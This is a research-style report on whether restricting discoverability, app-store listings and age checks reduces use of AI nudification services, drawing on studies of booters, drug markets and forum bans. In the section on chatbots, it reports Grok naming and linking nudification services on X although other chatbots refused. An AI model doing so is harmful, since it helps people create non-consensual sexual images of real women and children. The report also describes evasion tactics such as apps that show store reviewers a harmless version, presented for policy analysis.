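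The 51% fall in searches for Pornhub and the 48.1% rise in searches for its rival are percentages of different amounts, so they don't show how much of the loss the rival picked up. If Pornhub had 200 searches and its rival 100, Pornhub would lose 102 and the rival would gain 48, less than half of the loss. If both had started with 100, the rival would pick up nearly all of it. Google scales each search term to that term's own peak, so its figures can't be used to tell which case is closer to the truth. Lang and colleagues think that total use probably fell, and the journal version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), keeps that judgment. But searches for "porn" rose slightly, so it is still uncertain whether total use fell.

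VPNs can also make the law look more effective than it was, because a Texan whose VPN makes him appear to be in California drops out of the Texas figures and may be counted in California's. People can also search for VPNs after reading news about the law without using one. Most importantly for a law about children, Google's data don't separate minors from adults.

The size of the fall is also weak evidence about the effect of age checks themselves. Pornhub became unavailable in most of these states, so the study mainly measures the effect of a leading site leaving while its closest competitor stays.

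### Britain's checks since July 2025

Britain's rules covered more of the market. Since July 25, 2025, user-to-user pornography sites have had to use "highly effective" age checks, such as estimating age from a face or matching it to photo ID. They can't rely on asking visitors to confirm that they are adults, as the nudification sites in Gibson and colleagues' walkthrough did.

According to Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), 64 of the 100 most popular pornography sites in Britain had age checks by June 2026, including all of the top ten. Another ten blocked British visitors, and the remaining 26 did neither. In a larger sample, roughly 90% of the busier sites had age checks, compared with a quarter or fewer of the least visited.

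Ofcom examined estimated traffic to 58 sites from April 2025 to January 2026. Visits fell sharply at the sites that introduced age checks in July 2025. Traffic to the 17 sites that never introduced them stayed fairly stable overall, but 10 of those sites grew, by between 8% and 365%. The largest percentage increases were at sites that started with very few visitors. One site grew from nearly 10,000 visitors a day to about 25,000.

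Traffic to the 17 unchecked sites stayed stable, which is some evidence against a mass move to them. But Ofcom estimates that British users visit around 20,000 pornography sites, and the missing visitors could be spread thinly across the rest. Others may appear in the figures as foreign visitors because they use VPNs. The Independent's *UK porn site traffic plunges since age checks* reported a surge in VPN use alongside the fall in visits.

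In a poll by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child-protection charity, 45% of adult pornography users said they had visited sites without compliant age checks (*Age verification has changed the way adults are watching porn*, 2026). Some of them may have used the same sites before July 2025, so the figure doesn't measure displacement.

The best evidence on children comes from Ofcom's *Children's Passive Online Measurement Pornography services* (2026), which recorded the websites and apps that 701 children aged 8 to 14 used on their own devices. Tracking lasted 28 days per child, between October 2025 and March 2026. Fifty-four children, or 8%, visited a pornography site. Half of these children visited only sites with age checks, and 65% of all visits lasted less than ten seconds, which suggests that many children met an obstacle and left.

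Other children kept looking for pornography after Pornhub introduced age checks. One 14-year-old boy had visited only Pornhub in an earlier round of tracking, before it had checks. In the later round he spent an hour on 25 sites, up from 26 minutes, and nearly half of that hour was on one site without checks. Four other children visited pornography sites in both rounds. Across all five, visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to 8, and four of the five visited more sites in total than before. This is an example of displacement, but five children are too few to show how common it is, and they were older in the later round, which may explain some of the change.

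A single determined user can also change the overall figures. Ofcom counted 4,062 visits to pornography sites, of which 1,137 (28%) were to sites without age checks. That count excludes one child who made 1,441 visits to seven unchecked sites specializing in animated pornography. Including that child raises the share to 47%. The same restriction can therefore look very different depending on whether it is judged by how many children reach harmful material or by how much they see.

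Ofcom changed how it recruited and screened children between the two rounds, so it doesn't compare the rounds as a whole. The study therefore shows what children did once the checks were in place, but not how many fewer children reached pornography because of them. It probably also misses some workarounds, because turning on a personal VPN on an iPhone switched off the tracker.

Search engines helped children get around the checks. Of the children who visited pornography sites, 62% arrived directly from a search engine at least once. When Ofcom ran general searches for pornography in May 2026, a third of the results on Google's first page led to sites with neither age checks nor a block on British visitors. The share on Bing in June was 54%, though differences in method make the two figures hard to compare. Demoting those sites would make it harder for children to find replacements for the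 sites that check ages. Google and Microsoft's Bing have agreed to work with Ofcom on the problem.

Ofcom concludes that age checks work at individual sites but not yet across the whole sector. The number of top-100 sites with checks has fallen since January 2026 because sites without them have become popular enough to enter the list. Enforcement therefore has to follow users to these sites. By July 2026 Ofcom had opened investigations covering 88 sites, and 73% of those sites had added checks or blocked British visitors. Ofcom (2026) reports that it fined one provider a total of £730,000 in September and that the provider's site now has checks. Later that month, Ofcom (2026) began investigating whether Pornhub's checks met the legal standard.

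### Attacks for hire

Criminal services are a closer comparison for AI tools that exist mainly for abuse, because customers of criminal services can't switch to a legal version. Attack-for-hire services, often called booters, charge a few tens of dollars a month to flood a victim's website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Like nudification services, they sell a harmful result to people who lack the skill to produce it themselves.

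Action against booters is also unusually easy to evaluate. Researchers can run decoy computers that booters try to use in their attacks, and so count attacks across many services at once. If customers of a closed booter move to another, the total stays the same. Nobody has the equivalent for AI tools, which would be a count of fake images across every app and website.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) applied an interrupted time series analysis to five years of attack data. Taking down individual booters led to significant but brief falls in attacks. Wider disruptions had longer effects. In 2016 a large hacking forum closed the section where booters advertised, and attacks worldwide were lower for 13 weeks. In December 2018 the FBI made arrests and seized 15 booter sites, and attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks.

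The closure of the forum's market is the case most relevant to discoverability. Although it left the attack services running, removing a place where buyers met sellers had a longer-lasting effect than closing a single booter. Britain's National Crime Agency may also have slowed attacks by buying search adverts, from late 2017, that warned people looking for booters that attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign while attacks on American ones kept rising, though the two countries could have diverged for other reasons.

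A larger operation in December 2022 did not have a longer effect. American authorities seized 48 booter domains, and more seizures followed in 2023. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Collier and colleagues, 2025) found that over half of the sites in the first wave returned under new addresses, typically within a day. All the sites in the second wave returned, typically within two days. The replacements had 80% to 90% fewer visitors than the originals, even though they looked very similar.

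Attacks fell by only 20% to 40% after the first wave, for about six weeks at most, and the second wave had little effect. Traffic to the seized services showed a large and fairly lasting drop, but that measure alone overstates the success, because the number of attacks suggests that many customers soon found other suppliers. Vu and colleagues also found signs of a cumulative effect in underground discussions, where users worried more about getting caught and some operators left the market.

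### Drug markets and sex advertising

After the FBI shut Silk Road, the original and biggest dark web drug market, in October 2013, sales across the remaining markets soon recovered. For *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem*, Soska and Christin (2015) repeatedly copied the listings of 16 markets from 2013 to 2015 and estimated sales from customer feedback. They found that the trade as a whole also survived later police operations and frauds by market owners.

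Many sellers already used more than one market, so when one closed, they lost a storefront but kept their stock, skills and regular customers. Sellers could also move more easily than those in the Jersey City drug trade, because online markets earn fees from displaced sellers who join them.

Sex advertising also moved elsewhere after Congress passed a law in 2018 that made websites liable for facilitating prostitution and sex trafficking. Craigslist closed its personal ads, and the FBI seized Backpage, the leading site for sex advertising, that April. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that platforms had moved abroad and that advertisers had turned to social media, dating and messaging services. As a result, investigators found it harder to gather tips and evidence. The report did not estimate any change in the market's size, so it shows that advertising moved but not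 whether all of it did.

### Communities that move

A forum is harder to replace than a website that sells a service, because its value depends on the people in it. In late 2022 several technology companies tried to cut off a long-running forum whose members organized harassment campaigns. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2024) tracked the forum's posts and traffic as it lost suppliers, it moved between web addresses and some members moved to Telegram.

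The companies failed to close the forum. After several weeks of interruptions it was back at its main address, with about half its previous activity, active users and traffic. About 87% of casual users had left, compared with roughly half of the core members, which is consistent with friction deterring casual users more than committed ones. Harassment may have fallen by less than half, since the members who stayed were the most committed. The publicity also attracted newcomers, whose posts grew more toxic over their first weeks.

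Reddit had better results when it banned two hateful communities in 2015 and kept the rest of its site open to their members. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) compared those members with similar users of other communities. More of them than expected stopped using Reddit, and those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%. The communities they joined didn't become noticeably more hateful.

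This is good evidence that the ban improved Reddit, but it doesn't show what happened to people who went elsewhere, some of whom moved to a rival site with looser rules. The members who stayed on Reddit also still had moderators and other users around them who would object to hate speech, unlike a banned community on its own website.

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2021) studied two other communities that left Reddit for their own websites, one for supporters of Donald Trump and one for "incels", men who resent their lack of sexual partners. After the move, both had fewer posts, active users and newcomers. The Trump community also showed more signs of toxicity and radicalization, while the incel community did not show the same consistent increase.

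Posts could become more extreme because the same people changed or because moderate members left. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues matched accounts across the two platforms and found that departures did not fully explain the increase in the Trump community. Whether a smaller but more extreme group does less harm depends on what its members do. If a forum teaches people to make abusive images, fewer newcomers would probably mean fewer people learning how, but the remaining members could still make many images.

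### Why some reductions last

How long an effect lasts depends on more than the number of sites closed. The 2022 booter operation seized about three times as many sites as the one in 2018, yet attacks recovered sooner. Most of the seized services were back before customers had much reason to look for alternatives. Britain's piracy blocks also left the original sites running, but internet providers kept the blocks in place and had blocked some of the sites' mirrors as well. A restriction that regulators or companies keep updating should therefore last longer than a single large operation.

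Removing what an operator needs to rebuild also helps. The harassment forum kept its owner, its archive and about half of its core members, so losing a supplier disrupted it only temporarily. MrDeepFakes lost data as well as a supplier, and lost data is much harder to replace. Arrests can have the same effect when one person holds the passwords and the skills, but they are less effective in a drug market where hundreds of sellers can move independently.

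Users need a reason not to return, and that reason depends on the alternatives. Many film pirates could watch something similar legally for a few pounds a month. Booter customers could only switch to other booters, and their attacks resumed within weeks. Nudification users are closer to booter customers in this respect, but many may have been only mildly interested to begin with. For them, the impulse could pass after a few weeks without an easy tool, whereas a booter customer may want to attack an opponent every time he loses a game.

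Even the most encouraging results cover short periods. The studies by Danaher et al. and Lang et al. both ended after three months, and a fall over that period may only reflect the time people take to hear about a replacement. British regulators can now follow one restriction for years. Sites without age checks are growing more popular, which is an early sign that some of the restriction's effect may fade unless enforcement keeps pace.

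## Who uses nudification services, and how do they find them?

The effect of making a nudification service harder to find depends on how many of its users are casual and how many are determined. Nobody outside the industry has counted the two groups, but surveys, school cases, forum posts and web traffic each provide partial evidence.

### What young people admit to

Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026) has the newest figures on young users. Of 657 American teenagers surveyed in November and December 2025, 2% said they had used technology to make a deepfake nude of someone else. Thorn's earlier survey of people aged 13 to 20 also found 2%. The newer figure represents only about 13 people, so the matching percentages are weak evidence that the practice has stopped growing.

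Both figures are probably too low, since some teenagers won't admit to making such an image. In the earlier survey, Thorn found that 7% of respondents knew someone who, as a minor, had made a deepfake nude of another minor. This doesn't measure how many young people make them, because a whole class may know the same person.

The 24 people in the earlier survey who admitted making deepfake nudes are too few to show how common curiosity, revenge or any other motive is. Young people's answers about other age-restricted services give a rough idea of how much effort they make to get access. Thorn found that, of the minors who had used a platform before they were old enough, 63% had lied about their age, 8% had disguised their location and 4% had used someone else's photo ID. This suggests that few of them have practice in getting around stricter checks. The figures don't show how many would have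 given up if they had met such a check, because most of them probably never did.

Nudification sites rarely verify that their visitors are adults. Of the 163 sites ISD could reach from Britain on April 1, 2026, two did so, 61 only asked visitors to click "yes" to confirm they were adults, and 100 had no age check or disclaimer.

According to *It Takes a Forum*, nearly 90 schools in 28 countries have reported nudification incidents since 2023, with at least 600 identified victims. One North American case involved more than 60 alleged victims. Cases with many victims are more likely to come to light, so they are weak evidence about the typical user, who might make one picture and delete it. But they show that young people who gain access to these services can do serious harm, even as casual users. The boy at Issaquah High School taught his friends to use the tool he had found, so counting him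 as a single casual user would miss most of his effect.

### People who ask strangers for images

Some people post a photograph on a public forum and ask someone else to turn it into a fake nude. They often explain what they want and why, so they reveal more about their motives than website customers do.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* examined 80,366 posts on one 4chan board over 41 days in early 2026 and identified 16,876 requests for fake sexual images. About 75% were for images of people who weren't celebrities. The researchers interpret this as a shift towards people in the requesters' social circles. That is plausible, but some targets could be strangers whose photographs the requester found on Instagram. In earlier research, under 5% of targets were non-celebrities, partly because MrDeepFakes, a major source for that research, allowed only celebrity targets.

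ISD found several motives in posts from 4chan and other platforms. Many posters wanted sexual gratification, often mixed with a wish to control, humiliate or punish the woman in the picture. One poster asked for images of a teacher to endanger her job. Another wanted to put a fake nude in a woman's group chat because she was "ruining my friend's life".

But people who post on 4chan are a small and unusual group. The board received about 12,500 requests a month, while the nudification sites in ISD's study had over 40 million visitors a month. Someone who uploads a photograph to a website out of curiosity would not appear in the forum data.

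Even on 4chan, most requesters can't make the images themselves and rely on providers who have the software and the skill. *From Celebrities to Anyone* identified 61 named users who each posted at least five fakes. Together they posted 4,981 of the 24,105 fakes in the study, and one posted 780. Some appeared to want recognition, while others used free images to advertise paid work.

Requests peaked when the most prolific provider opened new threads. The offer may have prompted people to ask for images they would not otherwise have sought, or they may have been waiting for a provider to appear, in which case only the timing of demand changed. Request counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

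Asking strangers on 4chan is also an unreliable substitute for people who lose access to a website. The researchers found a matching response to only 22.6% of requests. They used face recognition to look for matches within the same thread, so the true rate is probably higher. *It Takes a Forum*, which studied a different 4chan community from June to November 2025, found replies to just 62 of 17,702 requests for images, or 0.4%. It used software to label the text of posts, which missed some replies, so the two rates aren't comparable, but both suggest that requests often go unfulfilled.

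Some forum users learn to make the images themselves instead. *It Takes a Forum* followed 172 named users who posted generated content and found that 71 had started in another role, usually chatting. Of those 71, 40 had interacted with people who shared instructions or tools before they posted any generated content. This fits the idea that teachers turn onlookers into producers. However, the study doesn't report how many people had similar conversations and never made an image. Another possible explanation is that the most interested users talk to more people, including teachers.

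### How visitors reach the websites

In March 2026, ISD identified 181 websites that let users turn photographs of real people into sexual images or videos. From December 2025 to March 2026, these sites together averaged over 40 million unique visitors a month, including more than 9 million at the largest site.

The monthly total of 40 million isn't a count of people who made fake nudes. It counts someone who visits three sites three times, and many visitors may leave without uploading anything. Some of the sites are general image editors or face-swapping tools with poor safeguards, so some of their visitors come for other purposes. The total also leaves out Telegram bots, phone apps and 21 of the sites that had no traffic data. The figures are estimates by Similarweb, which also estimated the effect of Google's deepfake demotion.

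ISD also looked at how people reached the ten largest sites, which received about 161 million visits from December 2025 to February 2026.

| How visitors arrived | Visits (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, for example by typing the address or using a bookmark | 84.5 | 52.5% |
| From unpaid search results | 40.3 | 25.0% |
| Through a link on another website | 26.0 | 16.1% |
| From social media | 5.8 | 3.6% |
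| From display advertising | 4.4 | 2.7% |

The large share of direct visits suggests that many visits come from people who already know the site. The ten sites averaged about 54 million visits a month and had at most 40 million unique visitors, the number recorded for all the sites together, so each visitor came at least 1.3 times a month on average. Most people may have come once or twice, or a small group may have come every day while everyone else came once. The number of people a restriction could stop depends heavily on which pattern is true.

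Similarweb estimated that 3.6% of visits came from social media. Thorn's earlier survey asked instead where people had first heard of a tool, and 71% of the young people who had made deepfake nudes had learned of theirs on social media. Both figures can be right, because a teenager who sees a site's name in a video may type it into a browser, which counts as a direct visit, or into a search engine. Every later visit may also count as direct. TikTok supplied fewer than 4,000 of the 161 million visits, yet the Issaquah student said he had found his tool there.

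The two sources also cover different products. ISD's traffic figures cover only websites, while Thorn's respondents could have used phone apps. *1 in 8 teens know someone targeted by deepfake nudes* lists app stores among the main places where young people learned about the tools.

YouTube was the largest social media source, with 1.82 million visits, followed by X with 1.3 million and Reddit with 691,000. Mainstream platforms sent most of the social media traffic, despite having rules against such content. Removing promotion from these platforms would directly affect only a small share of visits. It could affect a much larger share of first encounters, but the traffic data can't show how large.

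### What search engines and chatbots show

ISD ran simple searches related to nudification on Google, Bing and Yahoo, and all three returned links to nudification tools on the first page. The top results included articles that recommended particular apps or Telegram bots. These articles were often on niche sites about technology or pornography, and at least one was on a site about crochet.

Articles that list the "best" nudification sites make demotion less effective. If a search engine demotes every nudification site but leaves these lists near the top, a newcomer needs only one more click to reach a site. Writers often update the lists when Telegram removes a bot. A search engine would have to demote the lists as well to make the tools much harder to find.

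Promoters also exploit the reputation of other websites. *(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, Patane's 2026 report for the research company Graphika, describes promotional PDFs on dozens of university and government sites, including Harvard Business School's. Search engines tend to treat such sites as reliable. Promoters also used an AI platform to write articles they hoped would rank well on Google. Patane found 54 public chats containing such articles, 22 of which promoted the same nudification service. The others advertised AI companion or adult entertainment sites.

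Chatbots did better in ISD's test, where ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI, Microsoft Copilot and DeepSeek all refused to list nudification apps. Most cited the tools' harm or illegality. Such refusals could matter more as people use chatbots in place of search engines. In Thorn's newer survey, 67% of minors had already used a chatbot.

However, a chatbot that refuses one direct request may not refuse every time. Patane found public exchanges on X in which users asked Grok which app had produced an altered image, or which was best, and Grok named services and linked to them. Grok may behave differently on X than it did in ISD's test, or the wording of the requests may explain the difference. ISD also didn't track what people do after a refusal. Someone who then searched Google would find the tools on the first page of results, so even consistent refusals by chatbots may achieve little unless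 search results change.

### Who promotes the tools, and why

Many promoters earn a commission on the sales they bring in, and at least 12 of the 181 sites had pages for these affiliates. One site advertises commissions of up to 40% and claims to have paid affiliates $2.6 million, which would mean they brought in at least $6.5 million in sales. Patane could not verify the claim, and the site has an obvious reason to exaggerate.

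Ordinary users promote the tools for smaller rewards. ISD found TikTok users who said they received free credits for each video they posted. On Reddit, people shared referral links and offered to click on each other's links to earn credits. These rewards give even someone who came to make one picture a reason to tell others about the tool, which could bring in more users.

*It Takes a Forum* studied six Reddit communities over 165 days. Of the 3,683 posts and comments that mentioned a commercial nudification app, about two-thirds contained a referral link. The average promoter shared links only 2.4 times. One post about a Telegram bot attracted more than 380 replies with referral links, some in such quick succession that the researchers suspected automated accounts. Banning the few busiest promoters would therefore remove only a small part of the promotion. Ending referral rewards might do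 more, since most promoters put in so little effort that they might not bother without a reward.

What happened to one app is consistent with that idea. The app was the most mentioned in the six communities until October 2025, when its operator changed the terms of service so that it could end reward programs and remove credits from users' accounts. Mentions then dropped sharply, and most of those that remained were complaints about lost credits.

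The researchers take this as evidence that action by a provider can reduce promotion, and the timing supports this. But they counted mentions, not visits or images. If people had been posting mainly to earn credits, they would have stopped when the credits ended, even if just as many people still used the app. Some users also moved to alternatives.

Automated accounts promote the tools on a much larger scale. Patane found a network of about 45,000 accounts on X, very likely automated or fake, that posted more than 74,000 messages for one service between April 2025 and February 2026. The busiest accounts got almost no engagement. But ISD found that promotional posts on X with video averaged 891 engagements, compared with 21 for text-only posts, and one received over 33,500. The number of promotional accounts or posts could therefore be a poor guide to how many people see them.

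Paid advertising is a smaller source of traffic, but it still brought about 4.4 million visits to the ten largest sites in three months. Patane found four networks of Facebook pages running adverts for nudification services. Many used suggestive wording instead of explicit terms, and some linked to harmless-looking addresses that forwarded people to the real site. A platform that checks only an advert's text will miss adverts like these.

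ISD identified at least 36 nudification bots on Telegram. Operators often use a bot's description to explain where to go if Telegram removes it, sometimes with links to a backup bot or a related website. On Reddit, when someone asked what had happened to a missing bot, another user replied with a referral link to a different one. Affiliates profit from such referrals, so they have a reason to help displaced customers find a replacement quickly.

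### What if search engines stopped sending visitors?

ISD's traffic figures allow a rough estimate of what search engines could achieve. Let s be the share of visits that depend on a search engine, and r the share of those visits that would still happen by another route:

Fall in visits = s × (1 − r)

Suppose 25% of visits to the ten largest sites come from search engines. If search engines stopped sending visitors to these sites, and half of the people affected found another way there, visits would fall by 12.5%, or about 20 million over three months.

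This could be too low because many visits attributed to other sources may have begun with a search. A regular user who now types the address may have found the site on Google six months ago. A person who searches, opens a list of the "best" tools and clicks on one of them counts as a visitor from another website. If a fifth of direct visits and half of those through links on other websites began with a search, s would be about 44%, and visits would fall by 22% with the same r.

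That larger fall would take time because regular users would keep visiting at first. Traffic would decline as they lost interest and fewer newcomers replaced them. A study that stopped after one month could miss much of the effect.

The estimate could also be too high, because some people use a search engine to reach a site they already know by name. Suppose these people make up 40% of search visitors, and 90% of them would find another way in, compared with half of the rest. The overall r would then be 66%, and visits would fall by only 8.5%.

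| Assumption | s | r | Fall in visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only recorded search visits count | 25% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Some direct and linked visits also began with a search | 44% | 50% | 22% |
| Many searchers already know the site's name | 25% | 66% | 8.5% |

All the inputs except the 25% are guesses. Real search engines would miss some sites and lists, which would make the fall smaller. The formula also counts only visits to the ten largest sites, so a person who moves to a smaller site counts as a success.

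Stopping visits from search could cut the number of users by a larger share than the number of visits. Someone who tries a tool once adds one visit, while a regular customer may add 20. If search mostly brings in people who come once, stopping those visits would affect more than a quarter of users. It would prevent a smaller share of the images, though, if regular customers make most of them.

### Which users would give up?

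In the suicide research, substitution is low when restrictions cover most of the easy routes, people know of few alternatives, the motive is short-lived and the substitutes are less harmful. Users of nudification services differ in how well they fit these conditions.

Friction is most likely to deter curious newcomers. Many probably know of at most one tool. Only 31% of the teenagers in Thorn's earlier survey had heard the term "deepfake nudes", though some may have known the tools by another name. Interest that starts with a dare or passing curiosity may also fade within an evening. But nobody has followed such users to see whether they try again, and if only search engines demoted these services, newcomers could still find them through social media, adverts and friends.

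Regular customers fit this description much less well. *It Takes a Forum* found that 27% of the Reddit users who mentioned nudification apps had posted links to more than one, which shows that many of them know of alternatives. Some regular customers have also paid for credits they haven't used, which gives them a reason to look for the same service again if it moves.

People who want to punish or humiliate someone may know no more about the tools than a curious newcomer does, but a grudge can last for weeks, which gives them time to find another way to get the images. Extra friction could still stop some of them, particularly if their next option is to ask on a forum where most requests go unanswered. It would have almost no effect on the people who answer those requests, many of whom run image models on their own computers and don't need a website.

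Nearly all of these users are left with options that are no less harmful. A forum can be worse for the victim than a website because the requester gives her photograph to strangers. *From Celebrities to Anyone* found that some providers also asked for her name and her relationship to the requester.

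## Have removals from app stores made nudification apps harder to get?

Apple and Google banned nudification apps before 2026, but their stores still carried dozens of them. During 2026, outside testers checked the stores several times, and the companies removed apps after seeing the results. By October, both stores blocked searches for obvious words such as "nudify". But people who searched for an ordinary photo or video editor could still find apps that would undress a woman in a photograph. Adverts on social media led to other apps that looked harmless in the store.

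### A year of removals and retests

The Tech Transparency Project, which investigates large technology companies, published *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* in January 2026, during the scandal over Grok. The project searched both stores for terms like "nudify" and tested dozens of apps on AI-generated pictures of fictional women. It found 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's App Store that could show a clothed woman naked, partly naked or in something like a bikini. Since 38 were in both stores, there were 64 different apps. Google removed 31 of its listings and Apple removed 27 or 28 (counts differ), a little over half of the total.

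In April the Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* reported that Apple's autocomplete suggestions led to nine nudification apps and Google's to two. In three of seven App Store searches, the first result was an advert for one, and Apple sells those adverts itself. Google Play showed a row of sponsored apps, many openly pornographic. The stores were therefore promoting some nudification apps a few months after removing others.

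In March, ISD searched for terms commonly used to promote nudification apps and easily found them. It repeated the searches in June and found none. In October, the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026) reported that accounts registered to a 13-year-old boy could access 135 such apps.

| Test in 2026 | Searches | Apps found | What the companies did next |
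|---|---|---|---|
| January, Tech Transparency Project | Obvious terms, plus a list from the news channel CNBC | 55 on Google Play, 47 in the App Store | Google removed 31, Apple 27 or 28 |
| March, ISD | Common promotional terms | Easy to find in both stores | Not reported separately |
| April, Tech Transparency Project | Seven terms, top ten results | 20 of 49 on Google Play, 18 of 46 in the App Store | Google removed 7, Apple 15 |
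| June, ISD | Same terms as in March | None | Not applicable |
| October, Tech Transparency Project | Fourteen terms, top 15 results | 135 across both stores | Google suspended apps and restricted search terms, Apple changed its rules |

The October test was much wider than the April one, so the count of 135 isn't evidence that these apps became more common after April. In April the project checked up to 140 search results. In October it checked up to 285 for each pair of Apple and Google accounts, excluding searches the stores blocked. Several of the new search terms also described general photo and video editors, which the earlier tests had covered less thoroughly.

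The October test does show that the stores' age limits were weak. One account in each store had parental controls that restricted it to apps rated suitable for a 13-year-old and required a parent's approval for each download. Those accounts could still get dozens of nudification apps. Both companies base age ratings on what developers tell them about their apps, so a parent might approve a request for what looked like a harmless photo editor.

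### Why the June and October results can both be right

ISD took the empty search results in June as a sign that both stores had acted against the apps. They probably had, but empty results don't show whether they removed the apps or only blocked a search term. In April, a search for "nudify" still returned apps that could undress people. By October, both stores were blocking that word and three others, but more general terms still led to apps with the same abilities.

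Blocking the obvious search terms still adds some friction. It mostly affects people who know what they want to do but not which app does it, which may include a teenager who has just heard about nudification. He now has to think of another search term or leave the store. If four in ten of the top results still worked, as in April, he would have to try two or three apps on average. This extra effort might put off someone who was only curious.

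The nudification apps that remain in app stores are hard to identify from their listings. In *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) started with 420 store listings from searches for face-swapping apps, which put one person's face on another's body. They could test 155 of the apps, and tried four nude face swaps on each, using AI-generated faces and nude bodies. Of these apps, 109 (70%) allowed all four swaps, 16 allowed some and 30 blocked them all. None of the store descriptions mentioned nudification, and an app's popularity, terms of service and advertised uses didn't predict whether it had a working filter.

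A store would therefore have to test such apps to find the unsafe ones. Daffalla and colleagues recommend that Apple and Google regularly test a sample. Their test probably missed many unsafe apps, because it left out those that only swap faces in videos. Face-swapping apps are less convenient for abuse, though, because the user also has to supply the nude picture, while other apps need only one photograph. More than half of the unsafe apps charged for the feature, at an average of $5.47.

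Another 43 of the 420 listings had disappeared from their original addresses before anyone could test them. The stores may have removed them, or the developers may have withdrawn or moved them. With this much turnover, a later drop in how many of the original apps are still listed doesn't by itself show that a crackdown worked.

The difference between the two stores suggests that requiring safeguards might help. In the same study, 59% of the Android apps allowed all four swaps, compared with 80% of the iPhone apps. Google already required apps that generate content with AI to block prohibited material, while Apple had no such specific rule. The stores also have different developers, so the rule may not explain the gap, and even if it does, most of the Android apps didn't comply with it.

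Public testing also led some developers to change their apps. When the Tech Transparency Project retested three apps from its January list, they no longer produced nudes, though they still put a woman in a bikini. The developer of another app released an update within days of hearing from the project. A fix like this can protect people from users who already have the app, which delisting cannot do. But a reporter or researcher had asked these developers about their particular apps, which didn't happen for hundreds of others.

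One of the April cases shows why checking a famous app isn't enough. The Grok app refused to undress the woman in the test image, but a separate app that used Grok's image generator through xAI's service did so. Its developer said he hadn't known the generator could do this. He tightened the settings, raised the app's age rating, and changed its name, which had advertised a lack of censorship.

### Apps that look different to a reviewer

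Some developers hide what their apps do. In November 2026, WIRED described a network of more than 400 connected apps and web domains (quoted at length in Tsai, 2026, *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*). Many of the apps claimed to offer services such as language lessons or workout coaching. After each download, the app contacted a server that determined whether the user saw the harmless version or one that made explicit images and videos from uploaded photographs. The researcher who examined the code found no clear list of criteria for who saw the explicit version, but arriving from an advert on Meta's platforms appeared to be one trigger.

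A reviewer who opened such an app from the store would therefore probably see nothing wrong. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* that Apple gave WIRED a similar account. Apple said the apps had followed its rules when it reviewed them, and that the developers had later replaced the web content the apps displayed. The searches by ISD and the Tech Transparency Project could have missed these apps for the same reason, so even a search that found no nudification apps wouldn't show that a store was free of them.

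According to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network hiding sexually abusive* (2026), Apple removed 19 apps. The network behind them had been publishing apps for around a year, at times dozens in a week, so at its fastest it could have replaced those 19 within days. Removing listings one at a time is unlikely to make such apps much harder to get when an operator can publish new ones this quickly.

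An app disguised as a language tutor won't attract people who search the store for a way to undress someone, so its operator has to find customers another way. Many operators buy adverts on Facebook and Instagram. The news outlet Context found four apps that looked innocent in Apple's store while their makers openly promoted them on Meta's platforms for removing women's clothes. The adverts take users straight to the app's page, so they can reach it even if the store blocks related search terms.

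Adverts for nudification apps have been easy to place on Meta's platforms. Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* counted at least 11,336 that had appeared since February 2026. Meta eventually removed 85.7% of them, but an advert can bring in users before it comes down. Over three months in an earlier period, after Meta had announced new technology for detecting such adverts, researchers counted another 4,215. The Next Web (2026) reports that these reached an estimated 359,547 users in the EU and UK, or about 85 per advert. By the time Meta blocked the adverts for one website, the operators had often run hundreds more from new pages and accounts.

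The number of adverts is only a rough guide to how many people get a working tool. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* traced 4,431 adverts to just 13 websites and six apps. Some of the adverts seemed to lead to services that sought payment but never produced the images. Action against those 19 products could therefore have made thousands of adverts useless, at least until the operators launched new ones.

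Adverts and app stores have separate moderation systems (Greece Fact Check, 2026), so Meta sees an explicit advert while Apple or Google sees an app that looks harmless. Greece Fact Check also found that a third party that seemed to handle the promotion, rather than the app's developer, often paid for the advert. Store reviewers could look for disguised apps by following the adverts, and Meta could check what an advertised app does when someone reaches it through the advert.

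### Pressure from San Francisco and Apple's new rules

In July 2026 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, demanded that Apple and Google remove 13 nudification apps, eight from the App Store and five from Google Play. TechSpot reports that these apps mainly advertised themselves as face-swapping tools, and ISD had found nothing a month earlier when it searched with obvious terms. Both findings also fit the pattern of openly labeled nudification apps disappearing while apps with the same abilities remain.

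Chiu accused the companies of "aiding and abetting" the sale of illegal images by hosting the apps, processing their payments and keeping a share. Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits* (2026) reports that he gave them 28 days to remove the apps and cut ties with the developers. Cutting ties could do more than removing a single app, because a developer who loses an account can't use it to resubmit the same product under a new name. It could also cut off payments from people who already have the app. But a developer who can open another account under a different company name could still start again.

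Apple changed its rules in October, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it to comment on the tests with teenage accounts. The new rules explicitly prohibit apps that generate non-consensual intimate imagery and are stricter about hidden features. But Apple had already banned pornographic apps and undisclosed features. Tsai, a software developer, argues that Apple's review process can't stop an app from changing after approval, and that Apple can only punish the deception afterwards.

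That seems right about apps controlled by a remote server, but the new wording could still matter for the much larger group of ordinary editors without filters. Their developers aren't necessarily hiding anything, and some have added filters when asked. The wording matters less than whether Apple's reviewers now test for this. Repeating the test by Daffalla and colleagues would show whether the share of unsafe iPhone apps has fallen from 80%.

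### Why the download totals aren't a trend

The three Tech Transparency Project investigations gave very different totals for how often people had downloaded the apps, all from the analytics company AppMagic:

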